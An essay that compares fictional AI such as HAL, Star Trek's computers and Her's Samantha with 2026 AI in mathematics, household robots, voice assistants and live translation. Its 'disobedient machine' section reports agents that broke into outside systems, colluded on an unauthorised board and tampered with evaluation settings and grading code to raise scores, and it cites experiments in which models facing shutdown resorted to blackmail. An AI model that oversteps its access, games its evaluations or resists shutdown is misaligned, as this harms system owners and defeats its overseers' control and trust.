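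Copying has practical consequences that stories about a single machine leave out. A fault in a model appears on the same day in every office that uses it, and so does the repair. Two copies can also disagree, as they do in *2001*, where HAL's twin on Earth examines the same fault in the ship's antenna unit and reaches a different conclusion. The crew take this as proof that their HAL is defective. A disagreement between copies of a chatbot is much weaker evidence of a defect, because a chatbot picks its words partly by chance and may answer the same question in two ways.

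Most copies of a chatbot also run for only a short time. In the film, HAL has nine years of memories, and the audience pities HAL when it loses them. A copy of a chatbot starts each conversation with no memory of the others, unless the company has added a feature that stores notes about the user.

### Discovery

The top five works in Yu's ranking all score zero for research discovery. Robinson's computer runs a starship and narrates the novel, and Mike handles engineering and helps organise a revolution, but neither answers a question that human researchers had failed to answer. Yu found no work from before 2017 that describes widely used chatbots turning within a few years into agents that find new mathematics. He ranked the works by overall resemblance, so a story lower on the list may well include a machine that makes discoveries.

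The 1989 *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "The Royale" shows how little writers asked of their machines in mathematics. Picard, whose twenty-fourth-century crew includes the android Data, muses that Fermat's Last Theorem has gone unproved for eight hundred years. Andrew Wiles proved it five years after the broadcast. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's report *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

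That was a new form of an old proof, but AI has also produced proofs that nobody had found before. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to Smithsonian magazine. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

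On this trait, today's AI has overtaken HAL and Data, though unevenly. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published solutions or progress on 372 of them. No writer would have given Data the kind of sign error that led the company to withdraw three of the manuscripts the next day.

A machine that makes discoveries is also awkward for a storyteller. A July 2026 essay on the technology blog TechnoLlama argues that the computers in *Star Trek* are less useful than any leading model of 2026, and have to be, because the crew would have nothing to do if the ship's computer could work out at once how to defeat the enemy. The essay suggests that a lack of imagination may also be a reason in some cases. Outside fiction, Lenat had pictured machine discovery decades earlier. His doctoral project in the 1970s,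 a program that looked for patterns in mathematics, rediscovered addition, multiplication and prime numbers before its changes to its own code broke something it needed. In 1997 he hoped that Cyc would be making surprising discoveries by 2001.

### The disobedient machine

In Clarke's novel, HAL kills "without rancor", though also without pity. Its orders require it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, and the conflict between telling the truth and concealing it begins to disturb it. When the astronauts plan to disconnect it, it defends itself and the mission. Greenbaum also sees no malice in HAL. Other fictional machines have cruder motives. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), loathes humanity and keeps the last few people alive to torment them. Skynet tries to exterminate everybody after its operators attempt to shut it down.

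In 2026, real AI systems disobeyed on a scale that made news. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, investigated. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI reported that five agents also got into its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved the private grading code.

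These events resemble HAL's story in one important way, which is that the machine pursued its assignment by means its makers would have forbidden. Nobody ordered the agents into Hugging Face, just as nobody orders HAL to kill. Boyle (2026) notes in *Get a reality check on 'Blade Runner' and other AI visions* that there is no sign that OpenAI's engineers intended the break-ins.

The motives are much less alike. As far as METR could tell, the agents wanted higher scores, and its explanation does not mention power or revenge. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that wanted power would also begin by contacting other agents and accessing computers without authorization. The narrow aim therefore did little to limit the damage. Investigators also have to infer an agent's aims from its messages and actions, because its developers never wrote them down as rules and nobody can simply look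 them up in the model's billions of parameters.

The closest parallel in fiction to today's AI may be the Enterprise's computer, which viewers don't think of as dangerous. In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), the ship's engineer wants a mystery game in the style of Sherlock Holmes and asks for an opponent who can defeat Data, though he means Data playing Holmes. The computer creates a Professor Moriarty clever enough to become aware of the ship and interfere with its controls. The computer intends no harm, but it follows the request as worded and violates assumptions the engineer left unstated.

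Experiments have found a possible counterpart to HAL's wish to survive. In some tests, advanced models facing replacement or shutdown resorted to blackmail, typically by threatening to reveal an affair. Yoshua Bengio told Stone that he and others see "a sense of self-preservation" in many such experiments. Mitchell suggests instead that the models were trained on many stories about rogue AI and are playing that role. If she is right, stories like HAL's helped produce this behavior. She doubts that the difference would matter much to the victims.

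Commentators disagree about whom to blame for HAL's killings. Dennett argued that a machine could be morally responsible for a killing only if it could form beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He thought HAL met that condition and Deep Blue did not, because Deep Blue could not discuss or criticise its own way of playing. A language model can give a fluent account of why it did something, but nobody has established how closely such accounts match what happened inside it.

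Emily Bender rejects this approach for present systems. She told Boyle that talk of rogue agents builds a story around "what's fundamentally companies doing cyber crimes". The TechnoLlama essay criticizes stories of evil AI for nearly always blaming the makers, but Bender wants courts to hold the makers responsible. That is difficult in the United States because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires prosecutors to show intent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, calls OpenAI's engineers reckless, but the act does not punish recklessness. Some members of Congress want to amend it to do so.

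## Why did writing machines arrive before household robots?

Science-fiction writers usually gave robots manual work first. The factory in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* sells artificial workers who take over nearly all human labour, then revolt and leave one man alive. Isaac Asimov's first robot story (1940) is about Robbie, a nursemaid who plays with a little girl and cannot speak. In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a family's robot begins as a household servant and later takes up woodcarving and writing. Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, cooks, cleans and talks a lot. Even C-3PO of *Star Wars* (1977), who knows over six million forms of communication, joins Luke Skywalker's household as farm help.

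Real machines arrived in the opposite order. By the end of 2022, anyone could have a chatbot write a poem. In June 2026, ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* still described a helpful, lifelike home robot like Rosie as "mostly a pipe dream", though it said some developers were getting closer.

### From the Roomba to robots with arms

In 1999 Ray Kurzweil forecast that by 2019 robots would do people's household chores, teach them and settle their legal disputes. Flam, in *Why we still aren’t getting the future we hoped for*, compares this forecast with the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner that iRobot launched in 2002. Twenty years later, the Roomba still did not vacuum as well as a diligent person. Dyson's cheapest new robot vacuum costs $550, but Davis (2026), in *Dyson’s Latest Robovac Is Ideal for People Who Don’t Care About Mop-Bots*, writes that some rivals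 cost nearly $2,000 and that some of these expensive machines still fail at the basics.

Robot vacuums became common because they avoid most of what makes housework difficult. They roll over a flat floor, pick up only dust and crumbs, and do little harm when they bump into a chair. The home robots that companies began selling in 2026 have arms and must handle objects.

1X's NEO is the best known of these robots. Buyers who pay the full price get priority delivery in 2026, while subscribers wait longer, according to 1X's *NEO Home Robot*. The Robot Report writes that, according to 1X, NEO will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night from the first day. Remote operators handle chores that NEO does not know, and each session gives the robot an example to learn from. Weave Robotics was taking pre-orders in July 2026 for Isaac 1, an $8,000 laundry robot, as Morgan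 (2026) reports in *Forget the LG CLOiD*.

People in San Francisco can hire humanoid robots from Tau Robotics to clean for them, with human pilots steering the robots remotely. Tau charges $60 for a weekly cleaning by two robots and $100 for a single visit. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises a reporter's test of the service. On the first visit the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early, which Tau blamed on overheated equipment. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said the robots can already vacuum and mop without a pilot.

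Few humanoid robots do useful work yet. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 were installed worldwide last year. Zhou thinks only a few thousand are working and that customers bought most of the others for entertainment.

### What robots do without an operator

Robots have improved the most at folding laundry. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) describes a test of Memo, a two-armed robot on wheels, in homes it had never been in. Memo folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments without help, typically taking a little over two minutes each. The company left out socks, bras and underwear because people pair, sort or hang them rather than fold them. Sunday reports that an earlier model had learned to ball up socks and pull an espresso.

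In the autumn of 2026, Sunday put its Memo robot into 20 homes from its waiting list. According to the Chinese news report *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions and worked without remote control for 99.8% of the time. At its July speed of 35 minutes for fifteen garments, that work would take about 72 hours, so operators would have steered it for less than ten minutes in total. That is a great advance on a robot that needs an operator for the whole visit. A family may not mind Memo's speed, but it would also want to know how many garments were badly folded, which the 99.8% figure doesn't show.

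*Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French start-up Gobano that folded white towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry. It succeeded 99.5% of the time and reached 68% of a human worker's output.

For most other chores, the evidence comes from research laboratories. *RxBrain* (2026) tested its method on real robots, with 100 attempts at each task. *ZimaBlue* (2026) and *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) report results for two models in simulated kitchens, where a program calculates the effects of the robot's movements.

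| Task | Where | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes | Unfamiliar homes (Sunday) | 99% |
| Setting a table | Real robot (*RxBrain*) | 97% |
| Picking up rubbish | Real robot (*RxBrain*) | 68% |
| Closing a fridge | Simulated kitchen (*ZimaBlue*) | 96% |
| Loading a dishwasher | Simulated kitchen (*ZimaBlue*) | 54% |
| Loading a dishwasher | Simulated kitchen (*LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300*) | 23% |
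| Getting toasted bread | Simulated kitchen (*ZimaBlue*) | 28% |
| Getting toasted bread | Simulated kitchen (*LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300*) | 0% |

The tests differ too much for a strict ranking, but robots clearly do worse when a chore consists of several different actions. *PAIR* (2026) tested six robot models on chores that people said they would ask a household robot to do, which required 9.9 smaller tasks on average. None of the models completed a single chore in 120 attempts, although human operators could complete all of them by steering the robot.

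### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Others later called this Moravec's paradox. It seems paradoxical because people think chess is difficult and picking up a cup is easy.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so people now do both without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are bad at it and notice the strain. This explains well why people misjudge what is hard, but it is less good at predicting which abilities machines acquire first. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) restates the paradox and lists grasping objects, socialising and recognising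 emotions as easy for people and hard for computers. Chatbots have since become good at conversation and at identifying emotions, while grasping is still a problem.

*ICLWorld* (2026) tested whether six of today's language models could pick up a rule on the spot and apply it, either by using a computer or by controlling a robot. The best two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, solved 76% to 82% of the computer tasks but only 24% to 28% of the robot tasks. Since both sets of tasks used the same kind of rules, the models struggled with reading the camera images and carrying out long sequences of precise arm movements.

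### Why words were easier to learn than movements

People had already written a great deal of text for other reasons, and it could be used to train writing machines. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on roughly 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, more than 80,000 years to finish. Nobody has a comparable archive of housework. To learn a movement, a robot needs examples of what its joints should do at each moment and how hard its fingers should press. A video of someone washing up shows where the hands go but not how hard they grip, and a robot's hands have a different shape.

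Developers therefore have to make the recordings themselves. 1X and Tau record while their operators steer the robots, and Sunday records people doing chores while wearing or holding sensors. A thousand people recording chores around the clock would need more than 80 years to match the number of hours it would take one person to read Llama 3's training text.

Sunday's tests show how much such recordings matter. The team trained several versions of its model on different amounts of Sunday's large and varied collection of human recordings, then gave them all the same practice at folding clothes in the company's own rooms. The version trained on none of the collection succeeded 96% of the time in familiar settings but only 14% of the time in unfamiliar ones. With an eighth of the collection, the success rate in unfamiliar settings rose to 90%, and with all of it the model succeeded in all 50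 trials. Robots could long do impressive things in the laboratory that they failed to do in a customer's bedroom, and this experiment suggests that a lack of varied examples was a large part of the reason.

When recordings are scarce, engineers can let a robot practise in simulation, where it can fall a million times. This works well for running, because a runner's limbs are stiff and touch hard ground only briefly, and the equations for this are well known. As a result, humanoid robots have outrun Usain Bolt. A towel is much harder to simulate. It can crumple in endless ways, it rubs against itself, and the forces change abruptly whenever a finger touches it. If the simulation gets the friction slightly wrong, the robot learns a grip that slips on a real towel.

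Robots also need to feel what they are holding. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, says that NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control their grip, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Meta's humanoid prototype, Max, has a related problem with sight. Sandle (2026), in *Meta’s Max brings the ‘Rosie the Robot’ dream closer*, notes that a robot that can fold the laundry must also avoid tripping over the basket.

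Mistakes do more damage in a kitchen than on a screen. A language model can get a million mathematics problems wrong during training and waste only time and electricity, while a robot that learns by trial and error breaks plates. People also found chatbots useful long before they were reliable, because reading and correcting a draft usually takes less time than writing one. Watching a robot unload the dishwasher saves no time, and nobody can undo a broken glass. So a household robot has to be far more reliable than ChatGPT was in 2022 before most people would find it worth having.

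### A chore of fifty steps

Small errors compound over a long chore, as they do over a long argument. Suppose a robot has to load 25 dishes into a dishwasher, and picking up each dish and putting it in the rack are separate steps, for a total of 50. If the robot gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

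| Success at each step | Chance of 50 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |
| 99.98% | 99.0% |

In a household that runs the dishwasher every evening, a robot that gets 99% of steps right would have a mishap on about two evenings in five, and one that gets 99.9% right would have a mishap on about one in twenty. To finish the whole chore without a mistake 99% of the time, the robot could make only one mistake in about 5,000 steps.

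The calculation assumes that every mistake is final. If the 99% robot noticed and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand would fail, and it would do as well as the 99.9% robot. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as a tenfold improvement in dexterity. Gobano considers its robot's ability to recognise and correct errors a core part of the system, and Memo can pick a dropped shirt off the floor and carry on, but neither robot could recover from dropping a wine glass.

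Chores are also harder for robots when one mistake spoils the steps that follow. When Memo fails to fold a shirt, the rest of the pile is unaffected. At 99.1% per garment, about one in eight loads of fifteen garments would contain a failure, usually a single crumpled shirt that the owner can fold in a few seconds. In *PAIR*, by contrast, a robot often had to open an appliance and pick up an object before it could put the object inside. The models mostly failed at these earlier steps, so they placed objects successfully only 1.2% of the time. Clothes are among the hardest objects to handle, but laundry probably became the first chore that robots do well partly because a mistake on one garment doesn't affect the others.

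### "Wrong direction"

On 29 March 2024 the fantasy author Joanna Maciejewska complained on the social network X that companies were pushing AI in the "wrong direction". "I want AI to do my laundry and dishes," she wrote, so that she could do art and writing, not the other way round. The post had nearly three million views within a week, according to Upworthy's *Author explains why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art*. The next day she explained that she wanted AI to take over tasks people hate, such as taxes, and was not asking for a laundry robot.

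One reader replied that everyone wanted household robots, but art and writing had turned out to be much easier for AI than washing dishes. On this view, nobody chose to build writing machines first. Engineers had been trying to build household robots for decades, and Kurzweil, like Asimov, had expected them early. OpenAI's robotics team taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019, but the company later disbanded the team. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, explained in 2021 that the company could make far faster progress in fields where it had plenty of data.

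The same episode supports the answer that companies chose to build writing machines first. OpenAI could have paid people to record chores, as Sunday does now, but it decided to work on other things. Investors made similar decisions. Microsoft reportedly committed $10 billion to OpenAI in early 2023, while Figure, one of the best-funded makers of humanoid robots, raised $675 million in February 2024, a month before Maciejewska's post. Companies also decided how to use their models. The technology did not require them to sell picture generators to the public before they had built a good assistant for tax returns, which consist of words and numbers.

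Money probably did more to widen the gap between writing machines and household robots than to cause it. Investors wanted to pay for larger language models because earlier ones had improved quickly on text that cost little to collect. Equal spending on robots in 2015 would have had to pay for the recordings too, and the transformer, on which today's robot models also depend, had not yet been invented. Investors are now willing to fund robots well ahead of sales. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, raised about $465 million when it went public in November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies, after reporting revenue of $174,362 for the first half of the year. But the counter-reply is right about Maciejewska's clarified complaint, which was about the tasks that companies chose and only incidentally about robots.

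In *Why I Don't Want AI to Do My Chores*, Alberto Romero (2025), who writes a newsletter about AI, rejects the wish for AI to do housework. He accepts that a dishwasher is no substitute for a machine that does the whole job, but thinks people who are able to do chores can find a hidden joy in them. He has even less patience with enthusiasts who reply that an AI smarter than any human will one day invent a machine that does the dishes.

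A more modest version of that idea can already be tested, because a language model can control a robot directly. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models control real robot arms in six tasks. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones. The models could direct the arms through a variety of tasks, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish within a practical number of movements. Leet and colleagues think that general models may one day match the specialised ones that robots use now. If so, models that first learned to write would also do some household work.

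## Have fiction's talking computers and universal translators been built?

Companies sold the public talking computers long before they sold household robots. Apple built Siri into the iPhone in 2011, and in 2014 Amazon launched Alexa, the assistant in its Echo loudspeakers. Anyone who had watched *Star Trek* already knew to say the name, ask a question and wait for a voice to answer. But the assistants could answer only the kinds of questions their makers had planned for.

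### Assistants with a list

When Amazon had sold about 47 million Echo devices, Fortune reported that Alexa was handling an average of 130 million questions a day, fewer than three per device. People asked for music, the weather and sports scores, or had Alexa adjust the thermostat.

In 2023 Brian Chen, Nico Grant and Karen Weise of the *New York Times* asked former Apple, Amazon and Google staff why Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant seemed so primitive next to ChatGPT. MacStories' *The New York Times Declares that Voice Assistants Have Lost* summarises the answer as the assistants being "command-and-control systems". Such a program turns speech into text and compares it with a finite list of requests that programmers have prepared for, such as "Turn on the bedroom lights". According to Firstpost, the assistant replies that it can't help if a request is not on the list.

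Users found out what was on the list by trial and error, and many stopped trying. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, writes that he used Siri for reminders, timers, music and messages, and learned from its failures not to rely on it for anything else. Apple replaced it in September 2026 with a rebuilt version, Siri AI. The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests on the new version and was impressed.

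### From three programs to one

ChatGPT gained a voice in 2023. It could talk about almost anything, because a language model wrote its replies, but it was slow. In OpenAI's first voice mode, one program transcribed the user's speech, then the language model wrote an answer, and then a third program read it aloud. OpenAI put the average delay at 2.8 seconds with one model and 5.4 seconds with a stronger one. People in conversation usually leave a gap of about a fifth of a second between turns.

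The chain also lost information because the language model received only the transcript, in which a cheerful "fine" and a furious "fine" look the same.

In July 2024, according to *ChatGPT Gets seamless voice mode*, OpenAI introduced Advanced Voice Mode, in which one model did all three jobs. For such a model, developers cut sound into very short slices and give each slice a code from a fixed set, much as they cut text into words and pieces of words. The model then learns to predict the next code. It can pick up a speaker's tone and produce a tone of its own, and it does not have to wait for a transcript. OpenAI said the model behind Advanced Voice Mode answered in about a third of a second on average. Beebom's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* found that users could interrupt it, but it did not show the humanlike expressiveness of OpenAI's demonstration.

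Advanced Voice Mode still cut people off. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) attributes this to a small separate program called a turn detector, which guessed when the user had finished speaking. If it guessed too early, the chatbot interrupted, and if it guessed too late, the chatbot seemed sluggish. The detector relied on silence, but people also pause mid-sentence to think, and those practising a foreign language do so constantly.

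GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, does not pass sound through a turn detector. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model takes in sound continuously, even while it is speaking, and decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call another program. It can therefore say "mhmm" while the user talks, and stop when the user talks over it. It passes hard questions to a stronger language model and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back.

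Long calls are another problem because the model can handle only a limited amount of past conversation. According to Uberti and Malkani, the system prepares a second copy of the model with a condensed version of the call, runs both copies side by side, and switches to the second when it is ready.

OpenAI found that people preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7% of comparisons, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the language-teaching company Speak, an early customer, found that the new model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than older systems. Both figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Still, an improvement of roughly this kind is easy to believe, because removing a program that guessed from silence when a speaker had finished should reduce interruptions.

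### The Enterprise's computer

The computer in *Star Trek* answers when someone addresses it and then goes quiet. It looks things up, does calculations and operates the ship's equipment, and the crew rarely chat with it. By that description, such a computer now exists. More than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, and desktop users can control their computers and direct several agents at once by voice. The main shortfall is reliability, since chatbots still make confident errors. OpenAI also says that GPT-Live has a foreign accent or gaps in its fluency in some languages, problems the ship's computer never has.

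Today's voice modes differ most from the Enterprise's computer in manner. OpenAI trained GPT-Live to sound like an attentive listener, and it stays silent only if the user asks. Someone who gives brief commands, as Captain Picard does when he orders tea, might find this tiring.

### Samantha and the AI companions

A computer with a friendly voice is closer to Samantha in Spike Jonze's *Her*. She sorts out the hero's email soon after he switches her on, and later becomes his confidante and lover. Besides her voice, she has moods and ambitions, starts conversations, composes music, and says she loves him. Towards the end she admits she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Jonze meant the figure of 8,316 to shock the hero, but it now looks small for a popular chatbot.

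The number of people who have something like Samantha depends on what counts. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once, 52% used one regularly, and about a third had used one for friendship, emotional support, romance or other social purposes. The survey counted any AI that a person could talk to as a friend or character, and the 72% includes teenagers who tried one briefly out of curiosity.

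Companionship appears to be a small part of what people do with general chatbots, according to the companies' records. In 2025 Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support or personal advice, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. This does not contradict the survey of teenagers, because Claude is for adults, many of whom use it for programming. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so that is about 1.2 million people.

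The best evidence on how chatbots affect their users comes from a 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers assigned them at random to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Voice seemed better than text at first, though its advantage shrank among heavy users.

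By contrast, experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The experiments lasted a week at most and measured loneliness soon after each conversation. A chatbot could comfort someone every evening and still, over a year, take up time they would have spent making friends. Four weeks is too short to find out whether this happens. OpenAI says it will monitor emotional reliance on GPT-Live, which makes sense because a voice that is easier to talk to is probably also easier to become attached to.

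The voice and the intimacy that the film depicts now exist for people who want them. Samantha also has an inner life, but most experts hold that chatbots feel nothing. At the end of the film, Samantha leaves the hero. Something similar happened in 2023, when many users of the companion app Replika said that they were grieving after its maker changed the software and their companions stopped responding romantically.

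### What the fictional translators do

Douglas Adams's comedy *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which began as a radio series in 1978, features the Babel fish, a small yellow fish that lets anyone who puts it in their ear instantly understand speech in any language. The universal translator in *Star Trek* goes further by letting the aliens understand the reply too. It usually works so smoothly that the audience hears everyone speaking English and the characters seem to forget it is there.

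Both devices read minds. Adams's fish feeds on the brain waves of the people around its host and passes their meaning into the host's mind. In the 1967 *Star Trek* episode "Metamorphosis", Captain Kirk explains that the translator compares brain-wave patterns, picks out ideas that all intelligent beings share and supplies the grammar. Adams was joking, but the devices need some such mechanism to do what they do. A machine that reads thoughts can translate a sentence before the speaker has finished it, even in a language that is new to it, while real translators have only the sound to work from.

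### Live translation in 2026

Google began testing live translation through ordinary headphones in December 2025 (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). The version it released in June 2026 covers more than 70 languages and automatically detects which one is being spoken. Unlike systems that wait for the speaker to stop, it translates continuously and imitates the speaker's intonation and pace, according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. Users without headphones can listen by holding the phone to their ear.

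People have begun to use Google Translate's live translation for more than brief exchanges. Kapur (2026), in *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android*, reports that more than a third of live sessions last longer than five minutes.

Translation products vary widely in how many languages they support. Apple's earbuds support nine. Timekettle's latest earbuds support 52 (Rao, 2026, *These earbuds may be the only translation tool you need overseas*), but only 13 language pairs work without an internet connection. For written text, Google Translate supports close to 250 languages, according to PPC Land. That is under 4% of the world's languages, though most people speak at least one of the few dozen largest.

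Translation earbuds help only the person wearing them. Apple's *Use Live Translation with your AirPods* tells users to speak their reply and then either show the other person a transcript on the phone or play the translation through its speaker. If both people wear supported AirPods, each hears the other in their own language. Jewiss, who tested the feature in Japan, could think of no better way to reply with existing technology. Adams's Babel fish also helps only its wearer, so in this respect Apple's earbuds are closer to the fish than to the universal translator.

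### Why the translation comes late

Languages put words in different orders, so a translator who has only the sound must sometimes wait. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who begins "I met the man" and goes on to describe his red hat and blue suitcase. In English, the verb "met" is the second word. Japanese puts it at the end, after the hat and the suitcase, so the translator has to hold it for several seconds. In the other direction, the translator may hear the verb last and need it almost first. A system that doesn't wait has to guess, and a wrong guess can reverse the meaning.

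Engineers now train models to judge when they have heard enough speech to translate it. In *Babelfish*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished translations and used a model to estimate how probable each piece was, given only the first part of the recording. In one example, a piece of a Chinese sentence had a probability of about 1 in 2,900 after 1.6 seconds of English and 58% a third of a second later, so the words in between must have contained the information needed to translate it. The researchers marked each piece as ready once its probability reached about 37% of what it would be after the whole recording. They trained their translator on examples built from these timings, and it now chooses every 0.32 seconds whether to write or wait, without ever revising what it has written.

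Tests of the commercial services show how long the waiting lasts. The ranges in the table run across several sets of recordings.

| Service | Translating into | Output | Seconds behind the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Chinese, English | Text | 2.0–3.1 |
| Google | German, Japanese, Russian | Text | 2.0–4.2 |
| OpenAI | Chinese, English | Text | 2.9–4.9 |
| OpenAI | German, Japanese, Russian | Text | 3.7–8.7 |
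| ByteDance | Chinese, English | Text | 1.9–2.8 |
| ByteDance | Chinese | Speech | 5.3 |
| ByteDance | German | Speech | 7.9 |
| ByteDance | Japanese | Speech | 9.4 |

Deng and colleagues measured the text delays into Chinese and English, and Koshkin and colleagues measured those into German, Japanese and Russian. The speech figures come from *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026). All the text figures include network travel time. Deng's team ran its tests from mainland China and reached Google and OpenAI through intermediary servers, which probably added to those delays.

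Speech takes longer than text because a voice needs time to say the words. A human interpreter typically stays two to four seconds behind the speaker. The best services are already about as fast when they produce text, but slower when they speak. The delay hardly matters to someone following a lecture, but in a conversation it affects both the question and the answer. If each translation arrives four seconds late, a person who asks a question waits eight seconds for the answer, even if the other person replies instantly.

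Faster chips will not remove the part of the delay that comes from word order. Removing it would require knowing what the speaker is about to say, which is why the fictional devices use brain waves.

### How good the translations are

Researchers usually score translations with software trained to imitate human judges. Koshkin and colleagues tested Google's and OpenAI's services on one such measure, COMET, and found scores of 84 to 91 out of 100 from English into German, 78 to 86 into Russian and 64 to 79 into Japanese. Scores for different languages are not strictly comparable, but their order fits the example of the red hat. OpenAI's service mostly scored higher than Google's and took longer, as one would expect if waiting improves a translation.

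The measures also rank the systems differently. Babelfish, the model Deng and colleagues built for the earbud maker Timekettle, came first on COMET for nearly every set of recordings. On BLEU, an older measure that counts how many short sequences match a human translation, its average rank was between third and fourth of six. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that only human judges can settle which ranking is right.

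For *We tested Apple's Live Translation feature* (2026), the consumer organisation Which? had four bilingual people judge the feature by talking in Italian, Spanish, German and French about subjects such as their holidays. The translations were generally accurate, but "British Airways" became "Briti shareway", and a German speaker's remark that her sister had to work came out as "This time I have to work her". The testers found it distracting to hear the speaker and the translation at once, and ended up watching the speaker's body language and reading the text on the phone. Android Central's *AirPods Pro 3 vs. Google Pixel Buds Pro 2* found that both companies' earbuds can miss a whole sentence when someone speaks fast or in an unfamiliar dialect, or when the room is noisy.

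Such errors matter little to a traveller, and Jewiss never received the wrong order, but in a hospital they can be dangerous. In 2021 Breena Taira and colleagues had native speakers check Google Translate's versions of common instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. The translations kept the overall meaning 94% of the time for Spanish and 55% for Armenian. One Armenian version told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" instead of ibuprofen for pain. Some errors are harder to spot, such as a Chinese version that turned the blood thinner Coumadin into soybeans. Translation software has improved a lot since then, but it still tends to do worse in languages with less written material.

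An error can also go unnoticed until it has done harm. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that a US court had turned down an Afghan woman's asylum application because her written statement did not match her interviews. She had described going through an event alone, but the software that translated her statement from Pashto had changed "I" to "we". Neither she nor the court could read both versions, as is usual when people need a translator.

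### A language nobody has recorded

A translation system learns a language from examples, and the most useful examples are sentences that people have already translated. English and French have hundreds of millions of these, in laws, subtitles and parliamentary records. Most languages have very few, and many have hardly any writing.

Live translation needs even rarer material, recordings that include an interpreter's speech with its timing. Koshkin and colleagues note that these exist mostly for the official languages of the United Nations and are largely diplomatic and bureaucratic speech. They made their own data by having existing programs transcribe and translate 62,300 hours of audio, about seven years of continuous sound. Deng's team did much the same. Today's live translation programs therefore learn from earlier ones, so this method can't be used for a language that no program can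 translate yet.

A talking computer or universal translator must first recognise the words. In November 2025 Meta released speech-recognition software for more than 1,600 languages, and for 78% of them it got fewer than one character in ten wrong. The range of languages is impressive, but the software is still a long way from handling conversation. If one character in ten were wrong and the errors were spread at random, about 40% of five-letter words would contain a mistake.

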